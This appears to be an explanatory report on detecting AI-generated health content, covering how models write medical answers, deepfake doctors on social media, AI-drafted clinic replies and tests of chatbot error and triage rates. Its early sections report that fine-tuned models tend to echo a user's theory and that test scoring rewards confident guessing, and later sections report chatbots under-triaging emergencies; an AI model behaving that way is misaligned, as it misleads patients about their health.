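# Detecting AI-generated health content: the case for it and the evidence

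## What is AI-generated health content, and why would anyone need to detect it?

AI-generated health content is text, audio or video about health that comes wholly or mainly from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A chatbot's answer about chest pain counts, and so does a video in which an AI-generated physician recommends a supplement. The text comes from large language models, or models for short, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which about one-third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026.

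Since 2023, some researchers have argued that using these models responsibly in medicine requires tools that can tell their writing from a doctor's. Such tools try to identify where a text came from, not whether its advice is true, and much of the dispute over detection is about how well a text's origin indicates its accuracy.

### How a model writes a medical answer

A model writes by predicting what comes next. Software splits the user's question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Words with related meanings get similar numbers. The model's attention mechanism then weighs which earlier tokens matter most for predicting the next one. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* gives the example of "bank", which has one meaning after a mention of a fisherman and another after a mention of a customer.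 The model computes a probability for every token that might follow, adds one of the likely ones to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (Truhn and Kather, 2026) gives a medical example. When a sentence about a man with untreated prostate cancer breaks off just before his level of PSA, a blood marker for the disease, a trained model gives "elevated" a higher probability than "low". The model learned this association from its training text, not from a programmed rule about PSA. Together, many such associations serve many of the functions of medical knowledge.

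*A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words from huge collections of text written before a cutoff date, and it picks up the errors, biases and outdated advice in that text as well as the knowledge. Fine-tuning, which typically uses people's ratings of answers, then pushes the model towards helpful replies that follow instructions, but also leaves it prone to agree with the user. If a patient describes a favourite theory about a symptom, the model may repeat the theory in more polished language.

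A language model can get the grammar right and the medicine wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why models hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible, confident falsehoods. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, so a model can learn them almost perfectly. A one-off fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern, yet a model can still produce a date that looks right. For a simplified setting, the researchers prove that after pre-training, the rate of false statements about a kind of fact is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors. Models rarely get capital cities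 wrong, because the training text mentions them so often. By the same reasoning, a model should be reliable on the usual signs of prostate cancer and unreliable on a drug interaction described in a single case report.

Later training removes many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that abstains when it is likely to be wrong. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave wrong answers more than three-quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it left more questions unanswered.

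The wording of an answer gives little warning. In the tests that *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports, 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge of any kind. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged ones were wrong 40.2% of the time, so a reader who trusted only the confident answers would still have believed a falsehood two times in five. (That is the error rate on those test questions, not on medical questions at large.)

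Many newer systems search a database or the web before answering, which helps with outdated knowledge. Truhn and Kather point out that these systems still make false statements, and may attribute a sentence to the wrong source or mix up two drugs with similar names. This doesn't mean that any particular answer is probably false. But a person usually needs some knowledge of medicine to write fluent medical prose, so readers have learned to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge, and they can't do that with a model's writing.

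### One question, three answers

*MedAI Dialog Corpus (MEDIC)* (Ojo, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of the kinds of text a detector has to work with. It contains 1,880 doctors' answers from QuestionDoctors, a website where patients ask physicians questions. For each one, it also includes ChatGPT's answer to the same question and a version of the doctor's answer reworded by an automatic paraphrasing tool.

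One patient reported a low resting heart rate and asked whether the cause could be secondary adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol caused by a fault in the pituitary gland. The doctor called it "normal after severe stressful traumatic events", advised the patient to calm down, and said cortisol and thyroid tests would be needed if the problem persisted. (The printed question mentions no trauma; presumably the patient had described one elsewhere.) ChatGPT answered that adrenal insufficiency "can be one possible cause". It also listed drug side effects, other medical conditions and physiological factors, and twice recommended consulting a healthcare professional. The reworded version of the doctor's answer gives only the reassurance about stress, with "nothing to worry about", and omits the advice on tests.

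Ojo and colleagues found the same pattern in the rest of the collection. ChatGPT's answers tended to be longer and repeatedly urged the patient to see a professional, while the reworded answers were hard to tell apart from human writing. The example also shows that a text's origin is a poor guide to its quality. ChatGPT addressed the patient's actual question, which the doctor left to a later blood test. The reworded answer is arguably the worst of the three, because it gives the doctor's opinion in a machine's wording but omits the one sentence that would have protected the patient if the doctor was wrong. It is unclear whether a detector should classify that text as human or generated.

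### Three ways a model's words reach a patient

Whether readers need a detector depends on whether they already know where the text came from. Someone who types a symptom into ChatGPT knows the answer is AI-generated, so a detector would add nothing. They have the harder task of judging whether the answer is right.

AI-drafted replies, which a model writes and a clinician sends with or without changes, are a less clear case. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, all published between 2023 and 2025. The live trials ran mainly in the inbox of Epic's patient-record software, which many hospitals use, and often relied on OpenAI's GPT-4. Clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they sent. A detector is poorly suited to these messages because they mix the model's writing with the clinician's.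 The hospital also hardly needs one, because it can compare the sent message with the draft, as researchers commonly did.

The patient sees only one version, under the clinician's name. People in health care disagree about whether to tell patients more. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists tended to want patients to know when AI helps write portal messages, while physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding paperwork. One bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon should also seek permission for each type of suture. If hospitals don't disclose AI use, a patient who wants to know can only judge from the text.

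Detection matters most where the origin of a post or video is hidden. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook accounts, with more than 81.5 million followers between them, that share supposed health advice, much of it AI-made. As DeVerna and colleagues note, chatbot users at least know that their guidance came from AI, whereas someone scrolling past a post may never learn what produced it. There is no hospital log to consult, and the account's owner may have good reason not to say. A detector needs only the finished text or video, which is often all an outsider has.

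The three situations also overlap. When someone asks a chatbot a question and pastes the answer into a patients' forum, the forum's other readers don't see that it came from a chatbot.

### Where the argument came from

The call for detection dates from April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023) posted the preprint *Differentiate ChatGPT-generated and Human-written Medical Texts*. They presented the work as among the first on responsible artificial intelligence–generated content (AIGC) in medicine. A journal version, *Differentiating ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Medical Texts*, followed in December.

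Liao and colleagues' main reason was that medical information needs rigorous validation and ChatGPT's output had not gone through any. They wrote that false statements could lead people to misjudge the course of a disease or could delay treatment. They also worried that ChatGPT wrote well enough to deceive readers and let misinformation accumulate, and pointed to Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, which had banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong. They added that ChatGPT cannot take responsibility for a text's accuracy or for following ethical and regulatory rules, whereas a human medical writer does. Their other concerns were bias in the training data, leaks of private information and the lack of any law on who is responsible for an "AI doctor's" mistake. They asked for models to be introduced into medicine carefully, with open debate, and for AI-generated online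 content, especially medical content, to be labelled "Generated by AIGC", because more and more patients look for advice online.

Some of these reasons support detection better than others. Detection is relevant to deception and responsibility, but knowing that a model wrote a text does not correct bias in its training data or recover a leaked record. The evidence of harm was also thin at the time. To support the claim that ChatGPT's errors could delay treatment, Liao and colleagues cited a 2018 study of the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. They also worked with medical abstracts and radiology reports, which are very different from the advice a worried patient finds online.

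Ojo and colleagues closed that last gap by turning to patients' own questions. They argued that patients should be able to tell whether a reply comes from a qualified professional or an automated system, because people who know who is advising them can trust the health system and make informed decisions. They assumed that AI answers are inadequate for diagnosis, but they also cited with approval a comparison in which an AI system diagnosed about as accurately and safely as physicians, and they did not reconcile the two.

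By 2026 the emphasis had shifted from individual readers to oversight. DeVerna and colleagues observe that harm from a chatbot or an anonymous post usually leaves nothing that a doctor, regulator or researcher could examine, whereas harm from a clinician's advice or a drug leaves a chart entry or an incident report. Among other remedies, they ask social media platforms to detect, watermark and label synthetic health content, and to hold it back from wide distribution until experts have vetted it.

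### Who wants to know, and what for

Three terms recur in these proposals. A detector is software that examines a finished text and estimates whether an AI model wrote it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system adds to content while generating it. Software with the right key can find the pattern. Disclosure means telling readers, through a label or notice, that AI produced the content. Much of the appeal of detectors is that, unlike watermarks and disclosure, they don't depend on the cooperation of whoever makes or publishes the content.

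Regulators want to detect AI-generated content so that they can enforce disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form, and DeVerna and colleagues want governments everywhere to adopt equivalent rules for medical content. Honest publishers will follow such rules, but to enforce them against others, regulators have to find generated content that carries no mark.

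Clinicians want to know what a patient has read. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed Polish adults, mostly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% answered "No" when asked whether they had told a physician. The sample does not represent Poland, and the survey did not confirm that the visits took place, so the figure does not measure what patients conceal from their doctors during visits. The reasons are still suggestive, since 86.4% of those who answered "No" and had not skipped a visit on AI's advice feared a negative reaction from the doctor. A friendly question would probably achieve more than a detector, because a detector needs a text and patients usually arrive with a belief instead.

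Clinicians also need to know what AI has contributed to the medical record. Truhn and Kather want every AI contribution there to carry a label with the question asked, the sources and tools used, the model version and an estimate of confidence. They warn that without this label, correcting errors becomes guesswork. No detector could recover all of this information from the text afterwards.

Platforms need to decide what to label and what to remove. A Korean news report by 김 (2026), *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* ("Grandma, do you watch health YouTube?"), describes both responses. Of the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on the health of older people posted in April, 42 used AI, and 24 of those posed as the work of doctors or other experts. After a member of parliament raised the matter, Google Korea reviewed 100 videos from 51 channels. It closed 10 channels for breaking YouTube's guidelines, deleted the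 31 videos on them, added missing AI labels to 13 videos and stopped 10 from earning money. Proof that AI made a video is enough to label it, but not to close the channel.

### The case in four premises

Put together, the argument for detection rests on four claims:

1. Generated health advice is often wrong.
2. Readers cannot tell its source.
3. Knowing the source would help them.
4. Tools can reveal it.

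The argument needs all of these claims. "Often wrong" has to mean wrong more often than whatever the reader would otherwise have relied on, which may be a hurried doctor on a website or no doctor at all. If models turn out to give better advice, a label could steer people away from it. The claim that knowing the source helps is the easiest to overlook because it sounds like common sense, but it requires readers to become more careful with bad advice without rejecting good advice. Neither Liao and colleagues nor Ojo and colleagues tested this. They tested only whether tools can identify the source, and their results differed. Classifiers trained on the task scored high, while those not trained on it scored close to chance on patients' questions.

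## Where is AI authorship hidden from patients?

AI authorship is easiest to hide on social media, where anyone can post a video under an invented name. Patients can also unknowingly read AI-written text in replies from their own clinic, and such text can affect them indirectly through the medical papers their doctors rely on. Nobody has measured all three in the same way, and several of the best-known figures include all AI use, disclosed or not.

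### TikTok

The UK marketing agency Hallam published a much-quoted count, *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life impacting industries*, in July 2026. Its staff searched TikTok for 25 terms on health, money, education, careers and public information, using a new account to limit the influence of past viewing on the results. They collected 1,198 top videos, about 50 per term, and checked them by hand for signs of AI, such as synthetic voices, repetitive scripts, visual glitches and AI-generated music. They found such signs in 235 videos (19.6%). The share was 40% for health videos and 84% for the search "health tips" (42 of the first 50 videos).

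That one search raises the 40% figure considerably. The other health terms listed, "fitness" (44%), "doctor advice" (28%), "nutrition tips" (24%) and "mental health tips" (18%), average 28.5%. The reviewers also counted AI assistance as well as full generation, so the total could include a video of a real nurse talking over AI-generated music. Hallam does not mention checking whether the videos carried an AI label. The study is evidence that AI is common in these search results, but it doesn't show how often viewers weren't told about it.

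TikTok rejected the findings, saying in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* that they came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and did not accurately reflect the platform. The agency does sell social media services, and a striking number brings it good publicity. But a more serious weakness is that it published no error rate for its reviewers, so it is impossible to know how many human-made videos they took for AI or how many AI videos they missed. TikTok's statement, as reported, gave no alternative figure. According to IT之家's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's report on the study, TikTok took down the sample videos that the newspaper sent it.

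### Facebook, YouTube and Instagram

Journalists at Maldita.es searched for accounts that publish AI-made health content and counted them, so their totals are minimums and don't show what share of all health content is AI-made.

Of the 232 Facebook accounts identified, 84 (36.2%) publish videos of synthetic doctors, meaning AI-generated characters presented as physicians or AI-generated imitations of real ones. Thirty-seven accounts are presented as a doctor's own profile. Other accounts feature grandparents or healers. The 232 accounts have 81.5 million followers in total, counting each person once for every account they follow.

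Maldita.es' *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026) lists 1,046 YouTube channels with 23.7 million subscribers and almost 1.84 billion views. The channels publish in 33 languages, and more than three-quarters of them have appeared since January 2025. On Instagram, Maldita.es' *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026) counts 250 AI-generated health profiles with more than 53 million followers.

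Some of the YouTube videos are labelled "AI-generated content", although the investigation does not report how many. Similar videos on other platforms may not be labelled. A "Dr Camille Reyes", whose channel dates from June 2026, has labelled videos on YouTube and similar, unlabelled ones on Facebook. A few channels add a disclaimer that they are for educational purposes and no substitute for a doctor, but a viewer could easily mistake this for a real doctor's caution.

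### How the accounts make money

In Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026), 64% of the synthetic doctors identified sold products through their profiles. The sales route typically starts with a free video. On Facebook, a "Dr Alejandro Gómez" claims that four fruits "starve cancer cells" and tells viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive an e-book. Many did, and one thanked the doctor for the advice. Other accounts link to supplements, guides and books on outside websites.

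Accounts can make money without selling their own products. Maldita.es' *Meta is giving its “verified” blue check to AI-generated “doctors” and “healers”* (2026) describes 25 Instagram profiles that link to goods on Amazon and earn a commission on each sale. All 25 have the blue "verified" badge from Meta, Instagram's owner. On YouTube, one channel with over 1.6 million subscribers sells memberships for €1.99 to €24.99 a month, and others ask for donations.

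Some accounts sell nothing, at least for now. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), by a non-profit fact-checking group, reports that TikTok pays eligible creators who have at least 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in the past 30 days and videos longer than a minute. Several of the accounts it examined had far more than 10,000 followers. Accounts with large followings can also be sold. People behind the verified Instagram profiles told Maldita.es that one of the profiles could sell for more than €26,000. The trade in accounts might explain why one of the YouTube channels dates from 2006, long before AI could generate a video of a doctor.

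### How investigators established that AI was used

Maldita.es had unusually good evidence that the Gómez video was made with AI, because Google's Gemini detected SynthID, the watermark of Google's AI tools, in it. The watermark is strong evidence that a Google tool generated at least part of the video. If Gemini hadn't found it, that would have been only weak evidence against AI use, because the maker could have used another company's tools.

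In other cases, investigators used detectors. Science Feedback searched TikTok for "doctor advice", followed the app's suggestions of similar accounts, and found 18 synthetic doctors within a few hours. It ran videos through Hive, a commercial detector, which generally rated the speech as likely to be AI-generated. The Chinese report *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (澎湃新闻, 2026) describes how fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE examined "Sofía Salud en Casa", an Instagram character with over 240,000 followers. Hive, a second detector called TruthScan and a check for SynthID all indicated that the account's photos, videos and voice were artificial.

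The fact-checkers also found evidence of deception that required no detector, and it is a better reason to distrust Sofía than any score from Hive. Sofía offered her e-book at half price for 48 hours, but it had always cost €12.99. Two supposedly separate characters sold the same book through websites with the same email address.

The counts are uncertain for different reasons. The count of 18 TikTok accounts relies partly on Hive, and Science Feedback gives no error rate for Hive on such videos. The TikTok percentages rely on what an agency's staff could see and hear. For the 1,046 YouTube channels, Maldita.es explains how it gathered the data but not how it decided that each channel used AI. Many of the examples are blatant, and there is little doubt that hundreds of such accounts exist, but the exact percentages are less certain.

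### Invented doctors and imitations of real ones

Indicator's *AI generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* describes "Dr. Valentine", an avatar of an invented doctor in surgical scrubs, with more than 1.3 million followers. A woman tried to talk a relative out of believing the account's claims about hydrogen peroxide. The relative replied that nothing she said was checking out, "and this is a doctor and you're not".

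An imitation, usually called a deepfake, copies a real physician's face or voice and can start from genuine footage. *Revealed* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traces one set of fakes to a public health conference where David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, had spoken about health inequality. Someone altered the recording so that he appeared to talk about menopause and recommend a probiotic. The resulting video had more than 365,000 views. In Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026), the CNN doctor Sanjay Gupta says that fakes of him have deceived even some acquaintances.

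Physician deepfakes also vary in purpose. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sets out to sort these purposes. They include product endorsements, disinformation, engagement farming (posting to collect clicks and followers) and phishing (tricking people into handing over personal details), according to the summary of the article in *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026).

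When a video imitates a real doctor, people can ask that doctor whether it is genuine. Full Fact confirmed several fakes this way. If the doctor is invented, there is no real person to deny the video or complain about damage to their reputation, so viewers have to search for the doctor's registration or rely on a label or a detector.

Indicator's *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop* describes Vitality Sphere, a network of accounts with millions of followers whose videos include one of a piece of broccoli shadowboxing against cancer. The accounts named their expert as "Dr. Kim Bado", a pseudonym used by a real doctor. If a detector correctly flagged the broccoli video as AI-generated, viewers would still be wrong to conclude that no doctor was involved.

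### What happens when a real doctor complains

Taylor-Robinson learned of the videos from a colleague on 11 August 2025. His university reported them to TikTok, which said it had found no violations. After he and his children also reported them, TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules but left them online with limited reach. It banned the account after Full Fact wrote to the company on 24 September, and blamed the delay on a moderation error.

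In May 2026 a member of the public alerted Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon in Auckland, to a Facebook video in which she seemed to promote a "miracle cure" for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. She suspects that its makers used her practice's 117 educational videos on YouTube. Jones (2026), in *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video*, reports that she went to the police, New Zealand's online safety agency and two professional bodies, and still could not get Meta to remove it. The video ran as a paid advertisement that appeared only to the people it targeted, so she could not easily find it herself. She said Meta's reporting tools were "built for standard copyright issues, not sophisticated deepfakes". According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), Meta's reporting form asked for the address of a post, which the advertisement did not have.

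Perumal knew of no patient who had used the product. Some patients had tried to buy it, but their banks blocked the payments as fraudulent. She feared that anxious or elderly patients would stop the treatment that was saving their sight.

Doctors can also go to court. According to SmarterArticles, the Delhi High Court in October 2026 permanently barred social media accounts from using the heart surgeon Devi Shetty's likeness in fake videos, and confirmed an earlier order requiring Meta and Google to remove them. Few doctors will want to do this for each advertisement. *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) reported in September that there was still no clear way to get such videos taken down in Canada. The American Medical Association wants platforms, hospitals and AI companies to share the work of preventing impersonation so that it does not fall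 on the doctor (Narang, *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*).

Taylor-Robinson and Perumal both knew the videos were fake. They needed a platform that would act on that knowledge, so better detectors would have done little for them. Detectors could help more by letting a platform screen videos and advertisements before anyone sees them.

### Replies from the clinic

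In clinics, AI drafting of replies to patients is built into ordinary office software. Patients write to their clinicians through MyChart, the portal of Epic's patient-record software. EMARKETER's *Physicians are using genAI to respond to their patients’ MyChart messages* describes the process. When a message arrives, the software gives a model context from the patient's earlier messages and health record, and the model drafts a reply. The clinician reads the draft, edits it or approves it unchanged, and sends it. Clinicians can also ignore the draft. In a New York health system that NYU Stern describes, they could start with the draft, begin from scratch or use their usual reply screen.

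The available totals probably date from 2024, which is old for a practice changing this quickly. Nearly 15,000 clinicians at more than 150 US health systems were using the feature at the time of the EMARKETER report, and Epic's chief executive put the number of drafts at 1 million a month in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting and bring research insights*. Epic's *Real results right now* gives a newer figure of more than 85% of the company's customers using its AI, but this covers all its AI tools.

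Individual hospitals have expanded the practice. WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis, reports that drafting is now available to all outpatient providers there and produces thousands of drafts a month. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, announced in September that its clinicians also get drafts of the notes that explain test results to patients. Epic reports that clinicians there have written over 55,000 messages with the tool's help, and that those who started from the draft saved an average of nine seconds per result comment.

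Clinicians discard most drafts, though. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals through the New York system's software logs from October 2023 to August 2024. They used the drafts 19.4% of the time, and use rose from 12% to 20% as staff refined the model's instructions. The software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no response. If clinicians elsewhere did the same, a million drafts a month would lead to fewer than 200,000 replies.

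It is harder to say how many drafts go out word for word, because the New York figure counts every reply that began with a draft, however much the clinician changed it. Clinicians constantly edited drafts in the live trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which suggests that untouched drafts were rare. They have some reason to edit. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that AI answers often departed from what clinicians would say, based on a comparison with 146,000 real conversations. But clinicians don't always make the edits a draft needs. In a simulation reported in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 19 of 20 physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

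Editing may also become less common as the drafts improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients without knowing which system had written each reply. On a four-point scale of editing effort, where lower means less editing, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38. Drafts from the institution's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The clinicians only estimated the effort and did not send any of the replies. If the estimates are right, hospitals that adopt better models will send patients more of the model's wording, still under the clinician's name.

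### Medical papers

Few patients read medical journals, but their doctors do, and chatbots draw on them too. Language models helped to write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, according to the best-founded estimate, by Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. The estimated minimum reached 40% in some combinations of field, country and journal.

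Researchers measured how often each word appeared from year to year in more than 15 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, rather than running a detector on each abstract. After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delves" and "underscores" suddenly became far more common, although nothing in medicine had changed to require them. The method resembles the way epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. If earlier years suggest that 2% of abstracts should contain a certain word, and 7% do, then models probably helped write at least the extra 5%. Combining many such words raises this minimum, because different abstracts contain different ones.

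The true share is probably higher, because a model can write an abstract without using any of the telltale words. It could be lower if researchers picked up the new vocabulary from one another and began to use it unaided. The figure is also two years old, covers only abstracts, and does not distinguish researchers who had a model polish a few sentences from those who had it write everything. The method cannot identify which abstracts are responsible for the excess, so a doctor cannot use it to find out who wrote a particular paper.

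## How often is AI-generated health advice wrong, and whom has it harmed?

Published error rates for AI health advice range from 0.2% to more than half, largely because researchers have tested different models, asked different questions and counted different things as errors. The best recent models rarely make dangerous statements in simulated consultations, though the care they recommend often falls short. In the one large experiment with members of the public, people using older models did far worse than the models did alone. Few injuries have been recorded, but there is no system for recording them.

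### Half of the answers "problematic"

In one of the bleakest findings, researchers classed 30% of answers from five chatbots as somewhat problematic and 20% as highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. For the study, published in *BMJ Open*, they put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok in February 2025. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Two experts in each subject rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026).

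The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. They also chose subjects where misinformation is common. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Some of the models were already old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone asks a current chatbot an ordinary question. It is still worrying that the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions and seldom added a caveat.

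Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and classified the 5,025 links in the answers. Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%. The commercial share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. About a sixth of the commercial links led to businesses that offered a behavioural therapy for autism, not stem cells. The researchers suspect these businesses had published pages about stem cells to attract search traffic.

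This count of sources doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong. A chatbot can link to a clinic while warning against it, or give bad advice and cite a university. Grok had the fewest commercial links in this count but gave more highly problematic answers than expected in the *BMJ Open* study, although the versions and questions may well have differed.

It can also be hard to agree on what counts as wrong. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as giving answers "only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported both right and wrong answers. One person's verdict on 37 questions can't establish an error rate. Choosing a standard for judging the answers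 is also a problem, because the chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. If an agency's page is wrong, a chatbot that repeats it faithfully is accurate when judged against its source but not when judged against the medical evidence.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The most informative test of recent models is *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which models from 12 families acted as doctors in online consultations. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, played the patient from a script based on a published case report or a teaching case. The model under test asked questions, opened documents, gave advice, and recorded prescriptions and referrals. Other AI models then graded its work against each case's reference care plan, which at least two physicians had reviewed.

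OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a moderately misleading or potentially harmful medical statement in 0.2% of its consultations. The rate was 2–3% for Claude Opus 5.5, about 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 8.8% for Qwen3.8-Max. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash made such a statement in more than half of its consultations.

The care plans were much weaker. Zhu and colleagues checked up to six parts of each plan: diagnosis, tests, medication, procedures, referral and follow-up. A part failed if the model left out necessary care or added something substantially wrong, and a plan passed only if every relevant part passed. GPT-6 Astra's plans passed 30.2% of the time, and no model's plans passed more than 43.2% of the time. Astra did well on referral (86%) but poorly on medication (43%). Someone could therefore accurately describe Astra as wrong in 0.2% of consultations or in about 70% of them.

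The second figure doesn't mean that 70% of patients would come to harm. Many of the cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose case reports tend to be difficult, and the main comparison ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how a doctor would have scored. The results suggest a trade-off, because models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies tended to produce better plans but also more false statements. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash produced the best plans. Longer replies contain more claims, each of which could be wrong, although Zhu and colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't prove that length causes errors.

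The researchers work for Ant Group, a Chinese technology company with its own health chatbot. The larger worry is that AI models did the grading. When Zhu and colleagues had the same consultations graded three times, the results barely changed, but a grader can make the same mistake every time. *NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancer of the upper throat, shows how far AI graders and doctors can differ. An AI grader found major errors in 14.6% of GPT-5.1's answers and minor ones in 40.8%. In one comparison with physicians, however, it agreed with them on only 70.5% of the grading criteria, and recognised barely half of those that the physicians had marked as positive. (It was a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, and Zhu and colleagues had several models check medical accuracy.)

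*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) also provides some direct evidence of progress. It lists the errors that models made on Japanese-language questions about stroke care. In the October 2025 tests, GPT-5 produced two hallucinations and one critical mistake, and OpenAI's o3 produced nine hallucinations. In June 2026, four of the models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, made no errors of the kinds counted. Others still made some, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, which each made one critical mistake.

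### Do chatbots send emergencies to hospital?

Telling someone with an emergency to wait is one of the most serious errors in health advice. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and under-triage means giving advice that isn't urgent enough.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers wrote 60 cases, and three physicians set the correct urgency of each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race, gender or insurance, producing 960 conversations. ChatGPT Health rated more than half of the emergencies less urgent than the physicians had. It did well on obvious emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in one asthma case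 it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

The odds of the chatbot making a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high when a scenario played down the symptoms, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. The chatbot also showed suicide helpline alerts more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

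A re-examination by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, makes the exact under-triage figure of 51.6% look less solid. The figure represents 33 of 64 answers, which all come from four cases with 16 versions each. Two cases were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When given the basic version of each case, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four.

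The original test also made the chatbot answer in an unusual way, by choosing a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the four emergencies to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. The rate fell to 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten messages with a letter.

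In every free-text failure, the advice was to see a doctor the same day, which AI graders scored as less urgent than going to hospital at once. Also, 60% of the free-text answers told patients to seek more urgent help depending on something they were to check or report. A chatbot would normally follow that up in its next message, but the test ended after one message. The objection is reasonable, but the failures still count against the models, because in a severe asthma attack it can matter whether a patient gets help immediately or later that day.

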